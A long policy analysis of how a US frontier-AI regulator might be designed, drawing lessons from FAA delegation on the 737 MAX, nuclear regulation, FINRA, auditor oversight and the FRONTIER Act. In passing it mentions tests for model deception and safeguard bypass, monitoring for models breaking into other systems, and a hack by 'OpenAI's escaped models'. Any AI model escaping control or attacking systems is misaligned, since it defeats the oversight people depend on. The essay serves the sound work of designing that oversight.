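A new aircraft design needs a type certificate. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, explains that certification involves inspections, tests and a review of engineering data to show that the design meets minimum safety standards. The law lets the FAA delegate this work, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. Under a programme the FAA set up in 2005, a manufacturer forms a unit of its own employees to check the design on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees. It also chose them, once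 the FAA had approved its selection process.

The programme was meant to leave new or safety-critical features to the FAA. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

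One of the delegated items was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines affected the aircraft's stability. According to AIN (2019), an aviation news service, the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators that the agency had first kept oversight of MCAS as a new system and later delegated it to Boeing's unit.

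The committee's investigators found several warnings that stayed inside the company. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2015 another representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor.

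Boeing also had a reason to make MCAS look minor. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, calling it a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training, so employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. A representative of the FAA agreed to the plan. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's stabiliser at low speed. Within hours the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

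On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's harshly worded report, but the Department of Transportation's own inspector general reached similar conclusions about delegation. Its report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its members enough independence. It also found that both Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Some of the worst omissions therefore broke no rules; Boeing, for example, had no duty to send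 the FAA the result of the ten-second test.

AI rules could leave the same gap. If a law requires a developer to report only the results of specified evaluations, an alarming result from an informal experiment may go unreported. A better rule would cover any finding that bears on a serious risk, even if no standard required the test. A developer could also describe a much more capable model as an update to an old one, much like the argument that MCAS was only an addition. The EU's code lets a company skip independent tests for a model that is similarly safe to one already tested, so someone other than the developer needs to check claims of similar safety.

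### The case for delegation, and the 2020 reform

Elwell told the senators that without delegation the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. He added that Europe's aviation regulator relied on delegation even more. His estimate deserves some caution because he headed the agency under investigation, but there is other evidence that the FAA was stretched. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing oversight office had trouble balancing certification work with oversight. A company's engineers also know its product better than almost any outsider could, and they can notice a problem long before a formal review.

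Delegation's supporters can also point out that American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than ten million flights a year. The FAA relied heavily on delegation throughout that period, so the practice is evidently compatible with very safe flying. The House Transportation Committee argues that this success made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

But lack of expertise was only part of the problem. The people who worried about MCAS were experts at Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding representatives said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. In other cases, FAA managers overruled their own specialists' objections to Boeing designs. More engineers would not have helped much if those managers had kept siding with the company.

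Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. Under the new law, summarised in the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), the FAA must approve each new member of a company's unit, and neither the FAA nor the company may stop members from talking to FAA staff. Supervisors who harass or threaten members face a fine. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how people will react. Manufacturers must disclose all safety-critical information or face a penalty of up to $1 million.

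The law also authorised $27 million a year to recruit and keep technical staff. Elwell's figures imply $180,000 per employee, so that would pay for about 150 people if all of it went on new posts, far fewer than the 10,000 he said would be needed to replace delegation. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that those processes were not effective. The report covered how Boeing builds aircraft rather than how it designs them, so it is not a direct verdict on the reform, but it suggests that the FAA was still struggling to supervise the company.

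AI developers' advantage in expertise over governments is at least as large, so any regulator will probably rely on their staff for some of the testing. The 2020 law contains several protections that would require little from an AI regulator. For example, developers' testers could have a legal right to speak directly to the regulator and a duty to pass on serious doubts even when their managers disagree. This duty would make reporting part of the tester's job, whereas California's whistleblower rules protect some employees who choose to report.

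### Separating promotion from safety in nuclear power

In the first two cases, a company kept information from its regulator. In the third, the regulator, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had its own reasons to withhold information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made it responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and protecting the public from accidents. In 1957 it published a study that estimated a very severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s, which considered larger reactors, raised the estimate to about 45,000. The AEC did not publish the update, and the public saw it only in 1973.

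By then critics were attacking the commission's rules on radiation, the siting of plants and emergency cooling. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975. Another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and the development of nuclear power.

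After the split, the officials who could shut down a reactor were no longer responsible for growing the industry. In a separate decision, the NRC later began stationing inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, where they can watch daily work and read records instead of relying on the operator's reports. This is probably the most useful precedent for practices that outsiders can hardly see.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the promotional outlook of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) still influenced its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It also found that the NRC focused too much on licensing new plants and too little on the safety of existing ones. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, and a new AI regulator might likewise draw its staff from the Commerce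 Department or from AI developers.

Critics of the split say it made the regulator too cautious. The NRC takes the blame for an accident but gets no credit for the electricity from a plant it approves, so it has little reason to finish a review quickly or to drop a requirement that adds cost without adding much safety. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered in the rest of the 1970s, but the slump began before the NRC opened. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and construction costs and interest rates were high, so it is hard to say how much of the slump was the regulator's fault. Congress accepted part of the criticism in 2024, when it told the NRC to update its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

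The nuclear case supports moving the power to restrict AI models away from officials whose main job is to promote the industry. This is a concern with the Commerce Department because of its trade mission. The case gives much less support for thinking that separation is enough. An independent AI regulator would still need its own testers, a right to enter the company, and a legal duty to take into account the harm caused by delay.

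### Where AI differs

The Volkswagen investigation depended on a product that stayed the same. Nearly three years passed between ICCT's request for proposals in November 2012 and the company's admission in September 2015, and the cars were still on the road. If a leading AI developer replaced its model every two months, it would release about 17 models in that time. An investigator might find that the suspect model was no longer available, or that the developer had changed it since the original test. An AI rule would therefore have to require developers to keep a copy of each released version, along with the software and settings they tested it with.

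Outside researchers could buy or borrow a Volkswagen and test it without the company's help. They can also test a public AI model independently, but not one that only the developer's staff use. The legal limit on nitrogen oxides was set in grams, so a reading of 15 times the limit needed little interpretation. Most AI risks have no comparable unit, and a developer could respond to a bad result by disputing the test.

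Aircraft regulators have a different advantage, a long record of failures. According to Elias, the FAA requires airlines and repair stations to report serious malfunctions, keeps the reports in a central database and looks for trends. It can then order every operator of an aircraft type to inspect or replace a part. A type certificate normally stays valid indefinitely, so evidence about a design builds up over decades. AI regulators have a few years of incidents, mostly from models that developers have since replaced, and a fault in one model may not predict a fault in the next.

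When an aircraft design has a novel feature that no existing rule covers, the FAA can write "special conditions" for that design, meant to provide an equivalent level of safety. It has relied on these more as flight software has changed faster. An AI regulator could do the same for a new capability before a general standard was ready, but it would need enough staff to write the conditions before the developer moved on to its next model.

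The FAA's failure database would be easier to copy. Most of its reports concern faults that hurt nobody, which makes them useful for spotting problems early. California's reporting threshold is so high that even the hack by OpenAI's escaped models fell below it. To learn from failures as the FAA does, a regulator would have to collect reports of harmless ones too.

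## A self-regulatory body on the model of US securities regulation

American stockbrokers pay for their own supervision, as Boeing paid the people who certified its aircraft, but they do so through a single private non-profit, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA oversees the whole industry and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026 rival companies praised a plan to copy this arrangement for frontier AI, and the White House was considering something similar.

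### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would write and run tests for frontier models, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on national-security risks. Industry would provide most of the money, because good testers and large amounts of computing power are expensive.

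Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The tests would cover severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and would check for signs of deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. The body would revise the tests about once a quarter and drop saturated benchmarks. It would consult developers on the early tests but later write secret ones. If the situation became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

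A model would count as frontier if it reached certain scores on the body's benchmarks. This avoids arguments about how to count training compute, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. The body's review, like the White House's, would come too late for models that only the developer's staff use. The scheme would become compulsory once someone decided that the tests had proved effective, but Hassabis does not specify who would make that decision.

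Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the plan, but the heads of the leading companies disagreed on the details. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, while Altman favoured a US-led international forum.

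### A stalled order and a voluntary accord

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a similar plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. In mid-July the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Officials later circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organisation. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the draft had made no further progress, and Hess (2026) described the setback on 28 August in *US still pinning down AI approach*. There is no public record that the president has signed such an order since.

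On 29 September Trump signed a much lighter agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that each company should set up under the accord. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, including for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

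Because the controls apply during training, the accord covers some internal conduct that Hassabis's pre-release review would miss. But Trump called it only "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could therefore comply by hiring a lenient auditor to apply an easy standard.

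The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. This gives them one of FINRA's main functions, writing the industry's rules, but no agency has to approve their rules. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

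Five days after the accord, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Clayton is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He has also pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. But El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the published material that would give the Force power to enforce the accord.

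### How FINRA works

Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members and gets most of its funding from their fees. Its staff draft rules, examine members and bring disciplinary cases. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can add to them or delete them. A firm that disputes a penalty can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

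This kind of supervision can miss a well-hidden fraud. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a FINRA member, but FINRA's examiners had not uncovered his scheme when it collapsed in 2008. FINRA said he ran the fraud through an investment-advice business outside its authority. A body that could examine only released AI models could likewise say that a problem in an unreleased model was outside its authority.

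Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, avoids this problem by giving the AI body authority over a model's whole life, from the choice of training data onwards. Even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. The body would initially cover any developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations, and the government supervisor would later replace that threshold with one based on capabilities. Thomas prefers CAISI as the supervisor, enlarged and separated from NIST, because the SEC lacks the technical staff and the security arrangements for testing weapons risks.

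A private body's clearest advantage is that it can pay staff more. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, a salary Congress would be very unlikely to allow a civil servant. At that rate, CAISI's 2026 budget would pay for 15 people, and a staff of 200 would cost $200 million. He would raise the money through a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass it on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. If those customers spent $200 billion a year, a charge of 0.1% would be enough.

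The body could also exclude a developer from the market, which is a much larger penalty than the state fines. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would lose about $4.2 billion in sales during a one-month suspension. If the chance of getting caught were one in fifty, the expected loss would be about $83 million. That would deter a developer from skipping a test to save a week, which was worth at most $9.6 million in the New York example, but it would be slightly too little to deter an early launch worth $100 million.

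An AI body's threat to suspend a model may be less credible than it looks, though. FINRA can expel a small broker without much disruption to anyone but the broker and its customers. Suspending a model that hospitals, banks and government departments use every day would hurt those users too, and the developer would know it. With only about six large members, an AI body would also find it harder than FINRA does to set one firm's interests against another's.

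### What a private body may decide

US law limits how far a private body can use such a threat. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give a private organisation the final say over other people's legal rights, so a government agency has to keep that power.

FINRA ran into this limit when it tried to expel Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah. FINRA accused Alpine of violating an order to stop misconduct and began a fast-track proceeding that could have expelled it before the SEC reviewed the case. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA could not do this, because an expelled firm would probably go out of business before the SEC reviewed the decision. The court let the rest of the proceeding continue and did not rule that FINRA's whole structure was unconstitutional. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear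 Alpine's appeal.

Later that month, the Supreme Court upheld another private body's role in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private non-profit estimates how much money is needed by a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the charge that telecom companies pay. The Court ruled six to three that this is lawful because the non-profit advises the commission, which makes the decision. Under the commission's rules, the figures take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days.

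Together, the rulings suggest that a private AI body could write tests and recommend restrictions if an agency approved the tests and reviewed any exclusion before it took effect. Courts have not decided whether refusing to clear a new model should be treated like expelling an existing firm. To be safe, Congress could give the agency its own power to stop a dangerous release immediately.

Quarterly changes to the tests would need quick approval. Congress could copy the FCC's 14-day rule, but the supervisor would then need staff who could find a flaw in a biology test within two weeks. Without them, changes could take effect with no proper review, which would satisfy a court but not protect the public. The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan largely avoids the constitutional problem, because developers could refuse the tests. Making the tests compulsory would require a statute. Until Congress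 passes one, Thomas suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would protect participants from antitrust claims, and buy AI only from companies that met the resulting standards.

Thomas prefers a private board partly because the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, whereas only the board itself could remove its members. But the courts require the board's government supervisor to keep the final decision, and the president controls that supervisor. The board could therefore give honest advice that the White House disliked, but couldn't make the White House follow it. Critics worry instead that such bodies escape democratic control. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the Examiner called self-regulatory organisations opaque and unaccountable a year earlier, but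 argues that AI may justify one because it moves faster than federal rulemaking.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began to charge the issuers of securities instead, which gave them a reason to please the companies they rated. Government rules increased demand for high ratings by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated securities.

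The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those it gave that rating in 2006. Payment by issuers was part of the cause, but the rating agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so even an honest analyst could have given a bad rating.

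An industry-funded AI body would avoid one part of this problem if it were the only one, because developers couldn't take their models to a more lenient body. But Hassabis also wants outside auditors to help with the assessments, and the problem would return if developers could choose among them. Measurement would be a problem under either arrangement, since AI tests are less mature than credit models were.

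### Auditors after Enron

Large American audit firms used to inspect one another's work under the accounting profession's peer review system. Soon after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, Deloitte completed a review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and gave it a clean report. This casts some doubt on Thomas's argument that developers will want a regulator to scrutinise their rivals, because a firm that expects its rivals to inspect it the following year has a reason to be lenient.

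In 2002, Congress replaced the auditing profession's self-regulation with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a non-profit, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget. No more than two members may be accountants. Compulsory fees, mainly from listed companies, fund its work. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine, and they visit the largest audit firms every year.

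The inspectors still find serious faults in many audits. In 46% of the audits it examined in 2023, the board found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. That share fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% for the four largest firms. These rates exaggerate how common bad audits are, because inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Even so, outsiders would know little about these faults without an inspector who could read the auditors' working papers. An AI body would need the same right to read developers' test records.

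The PCAOB also shows that a body with stable industry fees can still be disrupted by its supervisor or threatened by Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the request of the SEC's new leadership. The SEC approved a smaller budget for the board for 2026 and has since replaced most of the board's members.

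### Five unsolved problems

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accept that a FINRA-style body could work, but they identify five problems that the proposals leave open: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

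Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a majority of public governors is enough to keep the body independent, because those governors' conflicts of interest can change over time. They would divide the work and its funding among different groups. Neutral funders would pay for specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing software and equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. They suggest pairing a defence research institute such as RAND with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

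The separation is affordable for specifications. At the $300,000 per specialist assumed earlier for CAISI, a team of 20 would cost $6 million a year, which a government or foundation could pay without industry's help. The team could use the shared equipment to try out its tests on real models. Evaluation is much more expensive, and companies would probably pay for a large part of it. Nguyen and colleagues would reduce the companies' leverage by putting several years of funding and access to models, including internal ones, in the same agreement, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw one while keeping the other. Their proposal gives nobody the power to punish a developer that breaks the agreement, so this design also needs a regulator.

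Finance offers the least help with national security. Unlike a FINRA examiner, an AI tester might discover how to attack a power grid, and a body with early access to every leading model would attract foreign spies. Hassabis would bring in federal agencies and national laboratories but doesn't explain what they could keep secret. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details. A small group of intelligence officials could use their knowledge of threats to improve the tests but could not write them. These arrangements would have avoided some of the secrecy around the White House's 2026 benchmark, although a public rating means little if its criteria are classified.

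The body would also need legitimacy abroad. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept the judgement of a body that American companies fund, and critics already complain about industry's influence on the EU's own standards committee. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and would protect funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. Allied testers would add expertise, as the British institute's record shows. Assessing a wide range of social questions could slow a body that has 30 days to review a model, so it would make sense to run those assessments separately from the pre-release tests.

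Hassabis's funding plan would do more to help the body recruit staff than to secure access to models. During the voluntary stage, developers would choose whether to share their models, and the body would have no legal right to see anything they withheld. High pay would attract staff but would not stop them moving between the body and the companies it reviews. Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships, long careers and conflict-of-interest rules to make testing a separate profession. Thomas would go further and license the safety officers inside companies who sign off on tests. Officers could then lose their licence for a false signature, which might make them more willing to refuse a manager who asked for one.

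Hassabis wants frontier models to pass a test before deployment, but Nguyen and colleagues think the science of measurement is too immature to certify models with confidence. They would instead certify the developer's testing process and continuous monitoring. Their approach suits models that change after release. But the 737 MAX got through an established certification process, and a developer with excellent procedures can still produce a dangerous model. A compromise would be to block a release only when a test shows clear danger, and to treat a pass as provisional evidence of safety. The body would then have to publish the error margins of its tests, which neither plan requires.

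### An evaluation clearinghouse

The accord and several other schemes let the developer choose its own auditor, a weakness that a clearinghouse would address. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The fees would also help new auditing firms enter the market. Developers would still pay for audits, but they could not reward a lenient auditor with more work.

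Suppose that there are three qualified auditors, and that each has an independent 20% chance of passing a model it should fail. A developer that can try all three has a

1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%

chance of getting at least one pass. If the clearinghouse picks one auditor and the result stands, the chance is 20%. The difference would be smaller if the auditors used the same flawed test and so made the same mistakes.

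Congress almost adopted this idea for credit ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to rate complex new securities, but the final law required only a study by the SEC, which never set up the system. The rating agencies had argued that assignment would weaken their incentive to do better work than their competitors. That objection is partly valid for AI, where a good evaluator may invent a much better test. A clearinghouse could respond by assigning more work to auditors whose earlier findings proved accurate, though identifying them might take years.

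Unlike Hassabis's standards body, the clearinghouse would leave testing to several organisations, so a single group's blind spot would do less damage. It would also stay closer to government, which would ease the constitutional problem but give the president more influence over accreditation. Its biggest weakness is that developers could choose not to join. Those with the most alarming results would have the strongest reason to stay away, unless a law or a major customer required an audit. Illinois could close much of this gap by accepting only auditors assigned by the clearinghouse for its compulsory audits.

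## Bills for a new regulator in the US Commerce Department

Congress is considering whether the federal government should license private AI auditors. On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four co-sponsors. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set rules for developers' safety frameworks and license "independent verification organizations" to judge whether the frameworks are good enough. Trahan has since revised the bill, and two stronger proposals have followed.

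The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the full draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it up by subject. The rules for frontier models went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the seven weeks between draft and bill fast for Congress.

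### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Their duties depend on their and their affiliates' revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
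| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A developer with $200 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over the three years would be in the federal bill's middle tier and would need a framework and an annual audit. One with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier. The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties would not apply to the first developer.

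A developer has to pass both the spending and sales thresholds to enter a tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI but sold only $40 million of services would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a framework or hire an auditor. This could happen if investors were willing to wait for a very capable model before the laboratory sold anything. A threshold based on spending alone would cover such a laboratory.

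The auditor checks whether the developer kept the commitments in its framework, while the verifier judges whether those commitments are good enough. The verifier also assesses models that the developer uses only internally. The wording of the audit requirement is very close to that of the Illinois bill.

The bill does little for compute reporting. It counts the operations used in the original training run together with those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the state laws do, but does not require anyone to report the total. A large developer's registration statement lists its names, addresses, owners and contacts. The Under Secretary may raise the threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but may not lower it. If better training methods made a dangerous model possible with 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

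### How verifiers would write much of the standard

The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment, after public comment. The requirements would have to address nine subjects, including how a developer sets risk thresholds, secures its model weights and responds to incidents. The bill does not clearly let the Under Secretary decide what the risk thresholds should be.

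The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for the verifiers' assessments, but the verifiers would propose the details. An organisation applying for a licence would have to submit a plan that names the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use and explains how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would then decide whether every element of the plan is adequate. Three licensed verifiers could use different biology tests with different pass marks, all officially approved. A developer would choose among them when it hired its verifier, and the bill does not require anyone to publish the plans.

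The verifiers would all apply the same general test, but it leaves them a lot of discretion. A developer must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose that a verifier values a model's benefits at $50 billion and sees a 1% chance that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is

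0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

so the model passes. A second verifier that puts the chance at 10% gets an expected harm of $100 billion and fails it. Current tests can't measure such probabilities precisely enough to say which verifier is right. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, which is common in cost-benefit analysis but gives the developer a reason to exaggerate the benefits.

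A verifier can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete, if it is no longer independent of the industry, or if models it verified turn out not to meet the general test. In the last case, it can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. This rule rewards honest warnings, but it also encourages verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, and a regulator might then miss the serious ones.

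Supporters see this flexibility as the bill's main advantage. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the technology is hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". However, the bill gives licensed verifiers almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity might persuade more organisations to apply for licences, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work.

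Licensing could also take a long time. The duty to hire a verifier begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier that has room for a client. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the first licence followed on 1 April 2028, existing developers would have until 1 April 2029 to hire a verifier, and the first assessment might not arrive until October 2029. By then, a developer that released a model every two months would have released 13 since the bill became law.

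If the Under Secretary licensed nobody, the duty would never begin. That could happen even without political interference, because the Under Secretary must find that an applicant's plan is adequate to "ensure" acceptable safety. Few scientists would promise that for a frontier model today, so the Under Secretary might reject every applicant unless they read the word loosely. A fixed start date, with government testers as a fallback, would avoid the problem.

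### When a verifier finds a problem

The verifier must send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate a milder version first. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is enough. The Under Secretary can see the unredacted report and its supporting evidence on request. That is a clear improvement on the Illinois bill, which entitles officials only to a redacted audit.

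The bill does not clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, so a company could say that it disagreed and release its model anyway. Because the verifier only reports, the bill probably avoids the constitutional problem FINRA faced when it tried to expel a broker, but someone in government then has to act on the reports.

The Secretary of Commerce could restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order would run for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that disobeyed an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, who is supposed to have the technical expertise, but the Under Secretary could not issue or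 block an order.

This procedure would have given Anthropic much more protection in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Secretary would have had to describe the risk and any way to correct it. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing, with a decision within 30 days and the burden of proof on the government. The Secretary would also have had to publish a redacted final order. The bill makes this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still cite a different ground, such as ordinary export control.

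One clause deals directly with technical standards. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the Secretary must apply them in a written technical assessment before making a final finding. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish methods, and a Secretary who wanted more discretion would have a reason not to.

The maximum fine for an ordinary violation is $1 million, and each day of a breach counts as a separate violation, a point the California and New York laws left open. A developer that skipped a promised test and stayed in breach for 60 days could therefore owe $60 million. If the breach gained it $9.6 million, as in the New York example, a $60 million fine would deter it as long as the chance of punishment was above 16%. The same fine would not deter a breach worth $100 million, even if punishment were certain.

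State attorneys general could opt in to receive confidential reports and could also sue developers, although a federal lawsuit would take priority. The federal attorney general and the Commerce Secretary serve the same president, but if the administration protected a favoured company, a state could still sue the company.

### An office without a budget

The main criticism of the July text is that it barely creates the regulator that the rest of the bill depends on. The Under Secretary appears in a single line of the definitions, as an official appointed by the Secretary. The bill authorises no money or staff and gives the office no special power to hire experts at higher pay. Large developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of the register. The Senate confirms the under secretaries who head NIST and BIS, but it would have no vote on this appointment.

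The June draft would have written CAISI into law and given it much more money, $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At the $300,000 per specialist assumed earlier, $100 million a year would pay for about 330 people. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI, so a separate increase in the centre's budget would not necessarily help the new Under Secretary.

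Supporters can reply that Congress often creates an office in law first and funds it later through the annual spending bills. Even the June draft only authorised money, which Congress would still have had to appropriate. Splitting the draft between committees may also explain why the funding and the duties were separated.

They also argue that private verifiers reduce the need for a large agency. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), written for the June draft, describes private organisations as inherently more agile than a federal regulator and able to use the same innovative methods as the laboratories. This is a reasonable argument for employing fewer testers in government, but the agency would still need expertise, because an official who can't tell a good biology test from a bad one can't license the people who run it. The bill lets the Under Secretary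 form expert panels to advise on licences, which would help, but a panel that meets occasionally could not read reports on five companies every few months.

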